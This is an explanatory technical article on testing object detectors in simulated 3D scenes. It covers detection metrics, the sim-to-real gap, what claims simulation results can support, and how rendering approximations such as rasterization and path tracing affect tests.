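# Testing object detectors in simulated 3D scenes: what the results can support in a safety claim

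## Object detectors, rendered scenes and the meaning of robustness

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated cars use detectors to find other road users, rescue teams run them over drone footage, and factories use them to follow assembly work. Developers usually test a detector on photographs labelled by hand. They can also test it on rendered scenes, which are images that a computer calculates from a 3D description of objects, surfaces, lights and a camera. The tester can add fog, lower the sun or put a child between two parked cars, and knows exactly where every object is. Computer vision researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how far results on such images apply to real ones.

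### Scoring a detector

Scoring starts with the overlap between boxes. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted box and a true box share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian fills a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The tester sets a threshold, often 0.5. A predicted box that reaches it is a true positive (TP), any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines as

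precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, is 1 minus recall.

In this example, a detector returns five boxes for an image with four pedestrians, A to D. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, with matches determined at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Each pedestrian can match only one box, so a second box on A counts as a false positive.

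| Box | Confidence | What it covers | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A, IoU 0.82 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | B, IoU 0.74 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | a road sign | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | C, IoU 0.55 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | A again, IoU 0.60 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

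With all five boxes, precision is 60% and the miss rate is 25%, because no box covers D. If the car acts only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8, it keeps the first two. Precision rises to 100% and the miss rate doubles to 50%.

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) describes the calculation used for COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. At each of 101 points along the recall axis, the calculation takes the highest precision available at that recall or beyond, then averages these values. In this example, the values are 1.00 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero after that because the detector misses D at every confidence threshold, so the AP is about 0.69. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, only box 1 still counts as correct, and the AP drops to about 0.26. COCO's headline score averages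 AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and "mean average precision" (mAP) usually also averages over classes.

AP is awkward to use in a safety claim because it does not depend on the confidence threshold at which the car acts on a box. It stays at 0.69 whether the car acts on five boxes or two, though the miss rate differs by a factor of two. *Localization Recall Precision* also criticizes AP for not indicating which confidence threshold to use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes AP as a tool for comparing algorithms that gives fairly little information about the absolute performance of a particular configuration.

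### Robustness

Robustness is how little a detector's performance falls when conditions such as light, weather, pose or surface pattern change. The simplest measure is the relative drop, (clean − changed) / clean, where "clean" is the score under good conditions and "changed" is the score under altered ones. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) used this measure to audit three detectors for finding missing people in drone images. They applied nine synthetic disturbances, including smoke, rain, motion blur and low light, at three strengths each to two sets of daylight photographs. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team cannot retune a detector during a mission.

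The three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall under rain on one of the two sets, but all of it on both sets under the strongest loss of light. A frozen threshold could cause such a collapse by itself, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also computed AP, which does not depend on the threshold, and it confirmed the result. Detection was similarly poor on real night-time drone images, with 2 detections for 759 people. This failure is also harder for an operator to notice than a misplaced box, because a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has missed everyone on it.

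The relative drop doesn't show the starting level (a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 are both 10%), and averaging over conditions loses more information. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, divides the mean score over 15 kinds of disturbance at 5 strengths by the clean score. This is useful for ranking detectors, but in the drone audit, where rain was harmless and darkness disastrous, such a mean would give one middling figure. A general measure of image quality doesn't predict the damage either. In the same audit, smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet one detector kept a recall of 0.391 under one and 0.058 under the other. Calling a detector "robust" therefore means little without specifying the condition, its strength and the score.

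Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied filters to existing photographs. A filter can darken a picture, but a tester needs a 3D scene to turn a car, move its shadow or park a lorry in front of a cyclist.

### What a rendered scene contains

A rendered scene has four ingredients: the geometry of the objects, a description of how each surface reflects light, the light sources, and a camera with a position and settings. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) describe an early and well-documented example, Virtual KITTI. It is based on KITTI, a benchmark filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine. They rebuilt five of the recorded drives in the game engine Unity, using the recorded positions of the cars and camera and ready-made 3D models for shapes and materials. They placed trees and buildings by hand. They simulated the sun with one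 directional light plus ambient light, and adjusted both until brightness and shadows resembled the recording. Each drive took about one person-day to rebuild. They then rendered seven variations of each drive: two with the camera turned 15° to either side, and one each for morning, sunset, cloud, fog and heavy rain. This gave 35 videos and about 17,000 frames.

The labels come from the same description. Unity rendered each moment four times, as a picture, a depth map, an image with every object in its own flat colour, and a map of motion between frames. The software got the true boxes by projecting each car's 3D box onto the image. In *Unity Perception* (2021), a later toolkit, a person labels each 3D model once ("chair", "motorcycle") and the software derives the labels for every image in which the model appears. *LychSim* (2026) calculates what share of each object lies behind another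 object or outside the frame, which a human labeller could not do reliably.

Simulators differ mainly in where the picture comes from.

- A game engine draws scenes made by artists, fast enough for interaction, with approximate physics. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is of this kind.
- A physically based renderer follows light through the scene by the laws of optics, and sometimes on through a model of the lens and sensor, as *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) did for about 5,000 city scenes.
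- Neural reconstruction learns a 3D scene from recorded camera or lidar (laser scanner) data and renders it from new viewpoints. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) credits it with faithful images close to the recorded route and poor ones for content and viewpoints that the recording lacks.
- A generative model produces the images itself, from a text prompt, a road layout or a first frame.

The distinction between rendered, reconstructed and generated scenes is becoming less clear. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced both neural reconstruction and a generative model that restyles CARLA's output on request, with different weather or architecture.

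### Why test in simulation

On a real road, fog comes with less light, wet asphalt and fewer cyclists, and any of these could also raise the miss rate on foggy days. In Virtual KITTI, the same cars stand in the same places with and without fog, so any change in the detector's output comes from the fog, or at least from the fog as Unity draws it. Gaidon and colleagues call this *ceteris paribus* analysis. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues from two defence research institutes, gives the same reason for using synthetic images as a probe.

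The other large attraction of simulation is that it can produce rare events. Waymo (2026), whose cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, introduced a generative simulator for scenes that it describes as "almost impossible to capture at scale", such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The same blog post also shows more ordinary hazards that probably matter more for a safety test, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

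Simulation can also save money. Gaidon and colleagues said KITTI's tracking benchmark had only 29 test sequences, all in similar good conditions, because recording and labelling were expensive. Their own pipeline produced 5 to 8 labelled frames a second on one desktop computer. The savings depend on the kind of simulator, though. The physically based renderer in *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (2019) needed 15 seconds for a low-quality image and 720 seconds for a high-quality one, on 16-core processors. *DecoupleGS* (2026) names the engineering work of making large collections of varied, detailed 3D models as the main limitation of game engines for testing, along with hand-made materials that still look different from recorded scenes.

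### Three parts of the sim-to-real gap

That difference belongs to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a detector's behaviour on rendered scenes and on the real scenes they stand for. Its causes fall into three groups. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) separates an appearance gap (texture, colour, lighting, reflectance) from a content gap (how many objects there are, of which classes, and their placement, pose and size). A little probability makes the division exact. Write the chance of meeting an image together with its true labels as

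P(image, labels) = P(labels) × P(image | labels).

The content gap is a difference between simulation and reality in the first factor, and the appearance gap is a difference in the second. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) likewise defines the appearance gap as the difference between real and simulated images of the same objects in the same places. A simulator whose pedestrians all walk upright on the pavement has a content gap even if each pedestrian looks photorealistic.

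The third part concerns the labels, which the formula takes as given. Labels follow rules about what to mark and how tightly, and those rules differ. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) lists disagreements between real datasets over what a class means, how finely to divide it, what counts as background and how to draw the box. A renderer applies its own rule with perfect consistency. Gaidon and colleagues noticed that KITTI's human labellers drew boxes slightly larger than the cars. Suppose the margin is 3 pixels on each side and a detector has learnt to reproduce it exactly. On a car of 150 by 100 pixels, its box still has an IoU of 0.91 with the renderer's tight box. On a distant car of 30 by 25 pixels, the IoU is 0.67, so the detection fails at every COCO threshold from 0.7 upwards, even though the box matches the labelling rule the detector was trained on.

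The choice of which objects to label can matter far more. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had KITTI's training images relabelled to mark every visible object, which raised the count from 39,597 to 63,348. On the same images, the AP of one unchanged detector, RT-DETR-L, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Much of the fall reflects a difference in convention, since the new labels include objects in areas that the original labellers had marked "don't care", and most of the additions are small or ambiguous. But a renderer that labels everything in view follows the new convention, and a tester who overlooks this could blame the graphics for a 50-point gap caused by labelling. Penquitt and colleagues found the ranking of detectors largely stable across their four datasets, except on KITTI, where Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that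 finds objects from text descriptions, rose from fourth of six to first. Gaidon and colleagues had guarded against the labelling problem by leaving out cars smaller than 25 pixels and setting limits on hidden and cut-off cars to match KITTI's as closely as they could.

### Testing on renders and training on renders

Most published figures on the sim-to-real gap come from experiments that train a detector on rendered images and then test it on real ones. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) is typical: a detector of vacuum pump parts, trained only on renders, had a recall of 98.5% on further renders and 75.5% on real images. A possible cause, according to the paper, is reflections on the metal, which are hard to render. The real images had labels without boxes, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. A safety test instead takes a fixed detector,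 usually trained on real images, and tests it on renders.

The 23-point loss cannot be assumed to apply in reverse, when a detector trained on photographs is tested on renders. A detector trained on renders can learn to rely on quirks of the renderer that no photograph has. A fixed detector trained on photographs has not learnt to rely on those quirks, but they may still cause it to make errors. The remedies also differ. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that, for training, several studies found more variety in the renders helped more than more realism. Variety helps because the detector learns to ignore whatever varies. A fixed detector learns nothing from the test, so testing it on a thousand varied but unrealistic fogs does not measure its miss rate in real fog.

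There is much less evidence on using synthetic data for testing than for training. In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues knew of no systematic study of models trained on real data and tested on synthetic data. Ten years later, Hofmeijer and colleagues still describe synthetic data as considerably less explored for validation than for training.

### Which conclusions carry over: the question of 2015

By 2015 the literature on graphics for computer vision looked contradictory. In *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) compared work from 2008 onwards. One group had tuned motion and depth estimation on simple graphics, got bad results on real video and judged the graphics useless. Another had ranked ways of describing image features in a photorealistic city, found the same ranking as in reality and judged the graphics useful. Veeravasarapu and colleagues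 argued that both could be right, because the groups wanted different kinds of conclusion. A qualitative conclusion is an ordering or a direction, such as that a detector misses more pedestrians in fog than in daylight. A quantitative conclusion is a number, such as that the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in fog, and it places much greater demands on the renderer.

Their companion paper, *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation* (2015), traces how an error travels. The virtual world departs from reality by some amount δΘ_W. The renderer G turns that into an error in the image, the vision algorithm V turns the image error into an error in its output, and the performance measure E turns that into an error in the conclusion, δC:

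δC = F(δΘ_W, G, Θ_G, V, Θ_V, E, Θ_E),

where each Θ stands for the settings of that stage. An algorithm that ignores colour will pass on little of an error in colour. Veeravasarapu and colleagues considered F too complicated to derive, and so they measured.

They mainly tested something simpler than a detector, the assumption in many surveillance systems that the pixels in a small patch keep their order from dark to bright when the light changes. The rank correlation ρ measures this, and is 1 if the order is kept perfectly and 0 if it is not kept at all. Averaged over whole scenes, ρ was 0.67 in simulation and 0.65 in real video in daylight, 0.46 and 0.54 in fog, and 0.24 and 0.26 at night, so the two ranked the conditions the same way and gave similar values. They disagreed on individual kinds of patch under changing sunlight. At the edges of shadows, ρ was 0.09 in simulation, which ranked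 last of six kinds of patch, and 0.60 in real video, which ranked third. So even the rankings found in simulation may not hold in reality when the comparison is more detailed.

The companion paper also reprints results from other researchers' experiments in training pedestrian detectors on rendered images. Three detectors trained on images from the video game *Half-Life 2* had average miss rates of 32.5%, 28.9% and 23.8% on a set of real photographs. When trained on real photographs from the same collection as the test set, they had miss rates of 21.3%, 18.4% and 14.4%. The detectors ranked in the same order both times, but the miss rates were about ten points higher after training on the game. Training on a different collection of real photographs gave worse results than training on the game, with miss rates of 38.5%, 39.5% and 32.3%, and reversed the ranking of the two weaker detectors.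 Some of what people call the sim-to-real gap is therefore the ordinary gap between any two collections of images.

Veeravasarapu and colleagues thought that one way to reach conclusions that hold in reality was to estimate the renderer's inputs in detail from real data, and that safety-critical systems might need this. They instead took what they called a middle ground, in which human experts choose the scene statistics and adjust them until the images look about right.

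## Stating the claim before running the test

Images that look about right may be good enough, depending on what the tester wants to conclude from them. A developer could use the same thousand rendered night scenes to support any of five claims, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the simulator must get right |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen | The cause of one failure in one scene |
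| Detector A is better than detector B | The order of two detectors on the same scenes |
| Night is worse than day | The order of one detector's scores on different scenes |
| The miss rate is x | The size of the miss rate, over a realistic mix of scenes |
| No unacceptable failure exists | Everything that could cause such a failure |

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests. They argue that finding failures, comparing versions, passing or failing a system and estimating its risk all need different evidence, so a study should name the decision it supports. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator adequate for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. Writing the claim down before the test also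 keeps a team from choosing a claim to fit the results.

### What the weaker claims need

If the detector misses a child in a rendered scene, that shows only that it misses that rendering. Showing that the failure can happen on a road requires reproducing it there, or on a test track with a dummy. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a real automated vehicle, using simulation to choose which cases to run on the track. *3DB* (2021), which describes a rendering tool for finding weaknesses in image models, reports that its findings in simulation predicted the models' behaviour in the physical world.

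It is cheaper to repeat the test in another simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this for three lane-keeping systems in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. On average, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator could be reproduced in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search ran on two simulators at once and favoured scenes on which both agreed. A failure that appears in only one simulator is more likely to be an artefact. But simulators can share the same error, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't establish that they match reality.

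To support the claim that detector A is better than detector B, the scores only need to be in the right order. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats correct ranking as the minimum for any synthetic benchmark. Synthetic images can rank algorithms well. *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (2022) compared rankings of algorithms that recognize the same person in pictures from different cameras. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two test sets give the same ranking and −1 if they give opposite rankings. The average was 0.866 between a synthetic set and real ones, and 0.870 between pairs of real ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.866 means that the two sets disagree on the order of about one pair of algorithms in 15. These are probably pairs with similar scores. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion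 in Visual Recognition* (2024) found that models moved by at most one or two ranks between real and synthetic obstructions, and concluded that the synthetic ones are a better proxy for large differences in accuracy than for small ones.

Comparing two detectors on the same simulated images is relatively safe because a badly drawn headlight may harm both about equally, though flaws in a simulation sometimes affect one network more than another. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran three steering networks on 92 pairs of similar simulated and real drives. For two of the networks, the average steering error in simulation was within 2.5° of the real one in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, it was that close in only 66%, and in the remaining pairs the simulated error was always larger. A ranking from that simulator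 would be biased against the third network.

The claim that night is worse than day lacks even this partial protection, because the two scores come from different images, and a renderer can simulate sunlight well and street lamps badly. Veeravasarapu and colleagues used five kinds of weather to test a standard model of how bad weather changes colours. The model fitted best in fog and worst in mild haze, both in simulation and in real photographs. But its fit in rain ranked second in the photographs and fourth in simulation.

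### Failures found and failures not found

The claim that no unacceptable failure exists is harder to support than the others because a team can check the failures it finds more easily than it can find the ones it missed. Suppose a detector would fail in 10 of 1,000 real scenes, and a simulator reproduces 8 of these failures and adds 10 false ones. The team can restage all 18 simulated failures on a track to find out which are real. The other 2 real failures are among the 982 passes, and the results don't show which ones they are.

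Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two kinds of mistake false alarms, which waste engineers' time, and false confidence, which can put a dangerous car on the road. They suggest stricter pass marks where false confidence is the more serious mistake, as long as the tester also reports the additional false alarms.

A clean result still has some value, which depends on how likely the test was to reveal the failure. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its detector misses pedestrians against a low sun. If its tests would reveal such a weakness 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 17%. If they would reveal it only 10% of the time, perhaps because the renderer draws glare poorly, a clean result lowers it only to 47%. Adding more scenes doesn't help if the renderer leaves out glare altogether. Besides the test results, the claim therefore needs an argument about what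 the simulator contains and what the scenes cover.

### Three sources of error in a miss rate

A claim about the size of the miss rate can go wrong in three ways, and a short derivation separates them. Divide the world into conditions s, such as day and night. Let e_r(s) be the detector's miss rate in condition s in reality and e_s(s) its miss rate there in simulation. The operating mix P gives the share of real pedestrians that the car meets in each condition, and the test mix Q gives the share of test pedestrians in each. E_P and E_Q are averages over these mixes, and R is the miss rate that the tester measures. The error in the result is the true rate minus the measured one, E_P[e_r] − R. Adding and subtracting E_P[e_s] and E_Q[e_s] gives

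E_P[e_r] − R = E_P[e_r − e_s] + (E_P[e_s] − E_Q[e_s]) + (E_Q[e_s] − R).

The rendering error, E_P[e_r − e_s], is the average difference between real and simulated miss rates. The scene-mix error, E_P[e_s] − E_Q[e_s], arises because the test's mix of conditions differs from the road's. The sampling error, E_Q[e_s] − R, arises because the test contains a limited number of pedestrians.

A hypothetical detector misses 2% of simulated pedestrians by day and 10% at night, compared with 3% and 6% of real pedestrians. Night makes up 20% of its operation but 50% of the test, because the tester wanted to study the hard cases.

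| | Day | Night | Operating mix (20% night) | Test mix (50% night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated miss rate | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Real miss rate | 3% | 6% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

With enough images to make the sampling error negligible, the test gives 6%, while the true value is 3.6%. The difference of −2.4 percentage points is all scene-mix error, and the tester can remove it without rendering new images by weighting the day results at 80% and the night results at 20%.

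The average rendering error is zero, although the simulator is wrong in both conditions. Its predicted miss rate is 1 percentage point too low by day and 4 points too high at night, and these errors cancel because there are four times as many pedestrians by day. They stop cancelling when the mix changes. If the operator cuts night driving to 10%, the predicted miss rate is 2.8% and the real one is 3.3%. If the operator drives only by day, the predicted rate is 2% and the real one is 3%, so the detector misses 50% more pedestrians than predicted. Agreement on the overall miss rate is therefore weak evidence for a simulator unless the rates also agree in each condition.

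The same simulator is accurate enough to support the claim that the detector performs worse at night than during the day. The simulated difference is 8 points and the real difference is 3, so the simulator's errors in the two conditions differ by 5 points. They would have to differ by more than 8 points for the detector to actually perform better at night.

How much of an error counts as rendering error depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Suppose all simulated pedestrians walk upright but some real ones crouch. If the tester distinguishes only day from night, the resulting error is part of the rendering error. If the tester also treats posture as a condition, part of that error counts as scene-mix error instead, and the tester can correct that part if the renderer can draw crouching people.

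More images reduce only the sampling error. Testing on a million pedestrians from this simulator, in the same test mix, would only make the 6% estimate more precise. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about repeated simulations in general, and add that results from scenes chosen to expose failures are not a direct estimate of how often those failures occur in operation.

### From missed frames to hazards

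A miss rate per image, even a correct one, does not measure how often accidents or dangerous moments occur. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames at 10 frames a second. One missed frame rarely matters, but five in a row delay braking by about 7 metres. With firm braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian is 16 metres ahead when the five misses begin, the car hits them at about 33 km/h instead of stopping just short.

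How often such gaps occur depends on whether the misses cluster. Take two detectors that each miss 10% of frames, and a pedestrian who is in view for 50 frames, or five seconds. If the misses are independent, a gap of at least five frames can begin at the first frame, or directly after a detection at any of 45 later ones, so the expected number of gaps is

(1 + 45 × 0.9) × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0004,

about 4 for every 10,000 pedestrians. Now suppose that after each miss the next frame has an 80% chance of being a miss too, with the overall rate still at 10%. The chance that a detection is followed by a miss is then 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.022, and the expected number becomes

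(0.1 + 45 × 0.9 × 0.022) × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or about 4,100 for every 10,000 pedestrians. That is roughly a thousand times as many dangerous gaps, at the same recall of 90%.

Missed detections are likely to cluster in practice, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture and a dark coat or a patch of glare lasts longer than a tenth of a second. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined the effect by adding artificial detection errors to a simulated car following another vehicle. The share of collision-free runs rose with the share of frames detected, up to about 75% of frames, and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. AP can also hide delays in first detecting an object. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found that most of the video detection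 methods they tested kept their AP but took far longer to detect an object after it appeared.

The software between the detector and the brakes also affects whether missed detections cause a crash. Most cars use a tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case where a car is stopped ahead. The tracker drops the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more in a row lead to a crash. Scattered misses do no harm in this system.

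*The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that a perception system is safe, requires a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions, because weather may make errors occur together. Errors other than missed objects can also create a hazard. In one of the template's cases, the detector picks up an oncoming car but repeatedly mislocates it, so the system misjudges the car's speed and turns left in front of it.

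Many other errors have no consequences, such as missing someone walking away on the far pavement. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes average precision for treating all errors equally, and proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

### Fixed images and driving in the loop

Letting the system drive is a more direct way to learn what an error does. In an open-loop, or offline, test, the images are fixed, so the system's output has no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next.

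Early comparisons of offline error and driving performance used networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 such networks and tested their driving in CARLA. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error on recorded images and driving success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. Adding images from side cameras strengthened the correlation to 0.77, probably because these images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course.

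Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios, both on fixed images and in the loop. A network passed on fixed images if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and passed in the loop if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on fixed images and failed when driving. In one scenario, a network's error never exceeded 1°, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre because small errors added up. The set-up partly explains why the results disagreed so often. The networks had learnt from sunny recordings, the scenarios included snow and fog, and the cars failed in 224 of the 270 drives, so any test that passed most drives was bound to disagree often with the driving results.

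Results for object detectors are more encouraging. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar-based detectors into the same driving system in CARLA. AP correlated at 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation with collisions to 0.96. The contrast may be partly because a missed object does not by itself push the car sideways, as a steering error does. It may also be partly because Schreier and colleagues computed AP on the scenes that each detector met during its own drive, an advantage that a fixed test set lacks. Their result supports using AP to choose between detectors, which takes four minutes per detector instead of three days, but it doesn't show how many collisions to expect from a given AP.

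Later work on complete driving models has not settled how well offline error measures predict driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models on longer and busier CARLA routes. Two error measures that had reached correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

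Other researchers use a compromise, letting the model's planned path play out for a few seconds in a recorded scene where nobody reacts to the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores of this kind with closed-loop scores for eight driving methods. The overall rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for the collision part of the score was only 0.45. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 training snapshots of a driving model and found that the collision measures correlated negatively with closed-loop driving, perhaps because recorded road users do not react as real ones do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats open-loop and closed-loop scores as different claims and recommends reporting both.

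Nearly all of these studies compare fixed-image scores with driving in a simulator. Only Aich and colleagues also used small robot vehicles, including a converted remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. On the longer routes in that study, a plain average of the control errors predicted the driving score better than their new measure did. Closing the loop also means that more of the simulation must be accurate, because the result depends on the brakes, the tyres and the reactions of other road users as well as on the images.

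Collisions are also too rare to distinguish good detectors from each other. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), five detection pipelines each controlled the brakes in 465 simulated drives, and between 2 and 8 drives per pipeline ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. The paper therefore also counts the times the car did not brake when the true state of the simulation required it. It presents the results as describing braking behaviour, not driving safety.

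## Rendering light, reflections and surfaces

A renderer calculates the light that reaches each pixel of the detector's input, whether the detector runs on fixed images or controls a simulated car. No renderer can do this exactly for a realistic street, so they all approximate. Some approximations only make the picture less attractive, but others remove a reflection or a patch of glare that would have hidden a pedestrian.

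### The rendering equation

Most renderers approximate the same formula, the rendering equation. It gives the light L_o that leaves a point x on a surface in a direction ω_o, for example towards the camera. In nearly the same notation as Veeravasarapu and colleagues use,

L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫_H f(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) cos θ_i dω_i.

- L_e is the light that the surface emits by itself. It is zero for everything except lamps, headlights, screens and the like.
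- L_i is the light that arrives at x from direction ω_i.
- f is the reflectance function (BRDF), the rule for how much of the light from ω_i the surface sends towards ω_o.
- θ_i is the angle between the arriving light and the perpendicular to the surface. Slanting light spreads over a larger area, and cos θ_i accounts for that.
- The integral adds up the light from all directions in H, the hemisphere above the surface.

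The hard part is computing L_i, the light arriving at x. Some of this light is direct, meaning it comes straight from a source. The rest is indirect, meaning it has bounced off another surface on the way, so finding it requires solving the same equation at that surface, which may in turn receive light from other surfaces.

A renderer that leaves out indirect light, such as light reflected from the ground, can make a test too easy. Suppose a pedestrian stands in an open field under an evenly overcast sky, wearing a grey jacket that reflects 40% of the light it receives. The front of the jacket faces half sky and half ground. Over asphalt that reflects 10%, the jacket is 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22 times as bright as the sky. The renderer gives 0.20, which is a small error. Over snow that reflects 80%, the true value is 0.36, but the renderer still gives 0.20. The rendered jacket is then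 25% as bright as the snow around it instead of 45%, so the pedestrian stands out too much.

The reflectance function, f, differs between materials. A matt surface looks equally bright from every side, so its f is constant. A perfect mirror sends all its light in one direction, and most materials fall in between. Water reflects much more light at shallow angles. A smooth puddle reflects about 2% of the light that falls straight down on it, but a camera 1.4 metres above the road sees a puddle 16 metres ahead at only 5° to the surface, where water reflects about 58%.

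Fog needs an extra equation, because air between the surface and the camera both removes light and adds some. The version that Veeravasarapu and colleagues give has four parts: the surface's own light, weakened on the way; light that the air emits; light that a droplet scatters once into the camera's view; and light that has bounced between several droplets. For even fog in daylight, this reduces to a mixture,

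seen = L e^(−kd) + A (1 − e^(−kd)),

where L is the brightness of the object, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and k the density of the fog. The difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the wall behind them shrinks by the factor e^(−kd). With k = 0.03 per metre, 22% of it is left at 50 metres.

### Rasterization and path tracing

Game engines mostly use rasterization. The engine projects each triangle of the 3D model onto the image, then colours the pixels it covers using the triangle's texture, its orientation and a list of light sources. This calculation leaves out the rest of the scene, so shadows, reflections and indirect light need workarounds. *SIDAR* (2023), which describes a set of synthetic images, mentions shadow maps and texture maps as typical ones.

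- For a shadow map, the engine first draws the scene from the lamp's position and stores the distance to the nearest surface. Anything farther from the lamp than that is in shadow.
- Screen-space reflections copy pixels from the picture the engine has just drawn. They cannot reflect anything that is hidden or outside the frame.
- With baked light, the engine calculates indirect light once, in advance, and stores it in the surface textures. If the tester then lowers the sun, the stored light still belongs to the old position.

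Path tracing works directly from the rendering equation. The renderer sends a ray from the camera through a pixel, follows it as it bounces through the scene in random directions, adds the light from the light sources at each point it hits, and averages many such paths. *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2017) describes the method as one that accurately simulates complex shapes, scattering in air and camera optics but requires a lot of computation.

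The random sampling leaves noise, and halving the noise takes four times as many paths. Suppose one random bounce in 1,000 from a dark wall would hit a small lamp. With 200 paths per pixel, about 82% of the wall's pixels get no light from the lamp, and most of the rest get five times too much. Path tracers avoid the worst of this noise by aiming extra rays at the lamps. This doesn't work for light that reaches the wall via a mirror or a puddle, so some of the effects for which people choose path tracing are also its noisiest. *Methodology for Building Synthetic Datasets with Virtual Humans* (2020) reports noise with transparent materials, for example. A neural network can clean up a noisy render, as in *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data* (2019), but it has to estimate the missing detail and could smooth away a faint figure in a dark corner.

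Rasterization is much faster than ray tracing, the general name for methods that follow rays through a scene. On driving scenes reconstructed from recordings, *Uni-Gaussians* (2025) measured 0.008 seconds per image with rasterization and 0.667 seconds with ray tracing. At those speeds, 100,000 test images take 13 minutes and 18.5 hours, respectively. The paper describes both methods as satisfactory for camera images, but found ray tracing far more accurate for simulated lidar.

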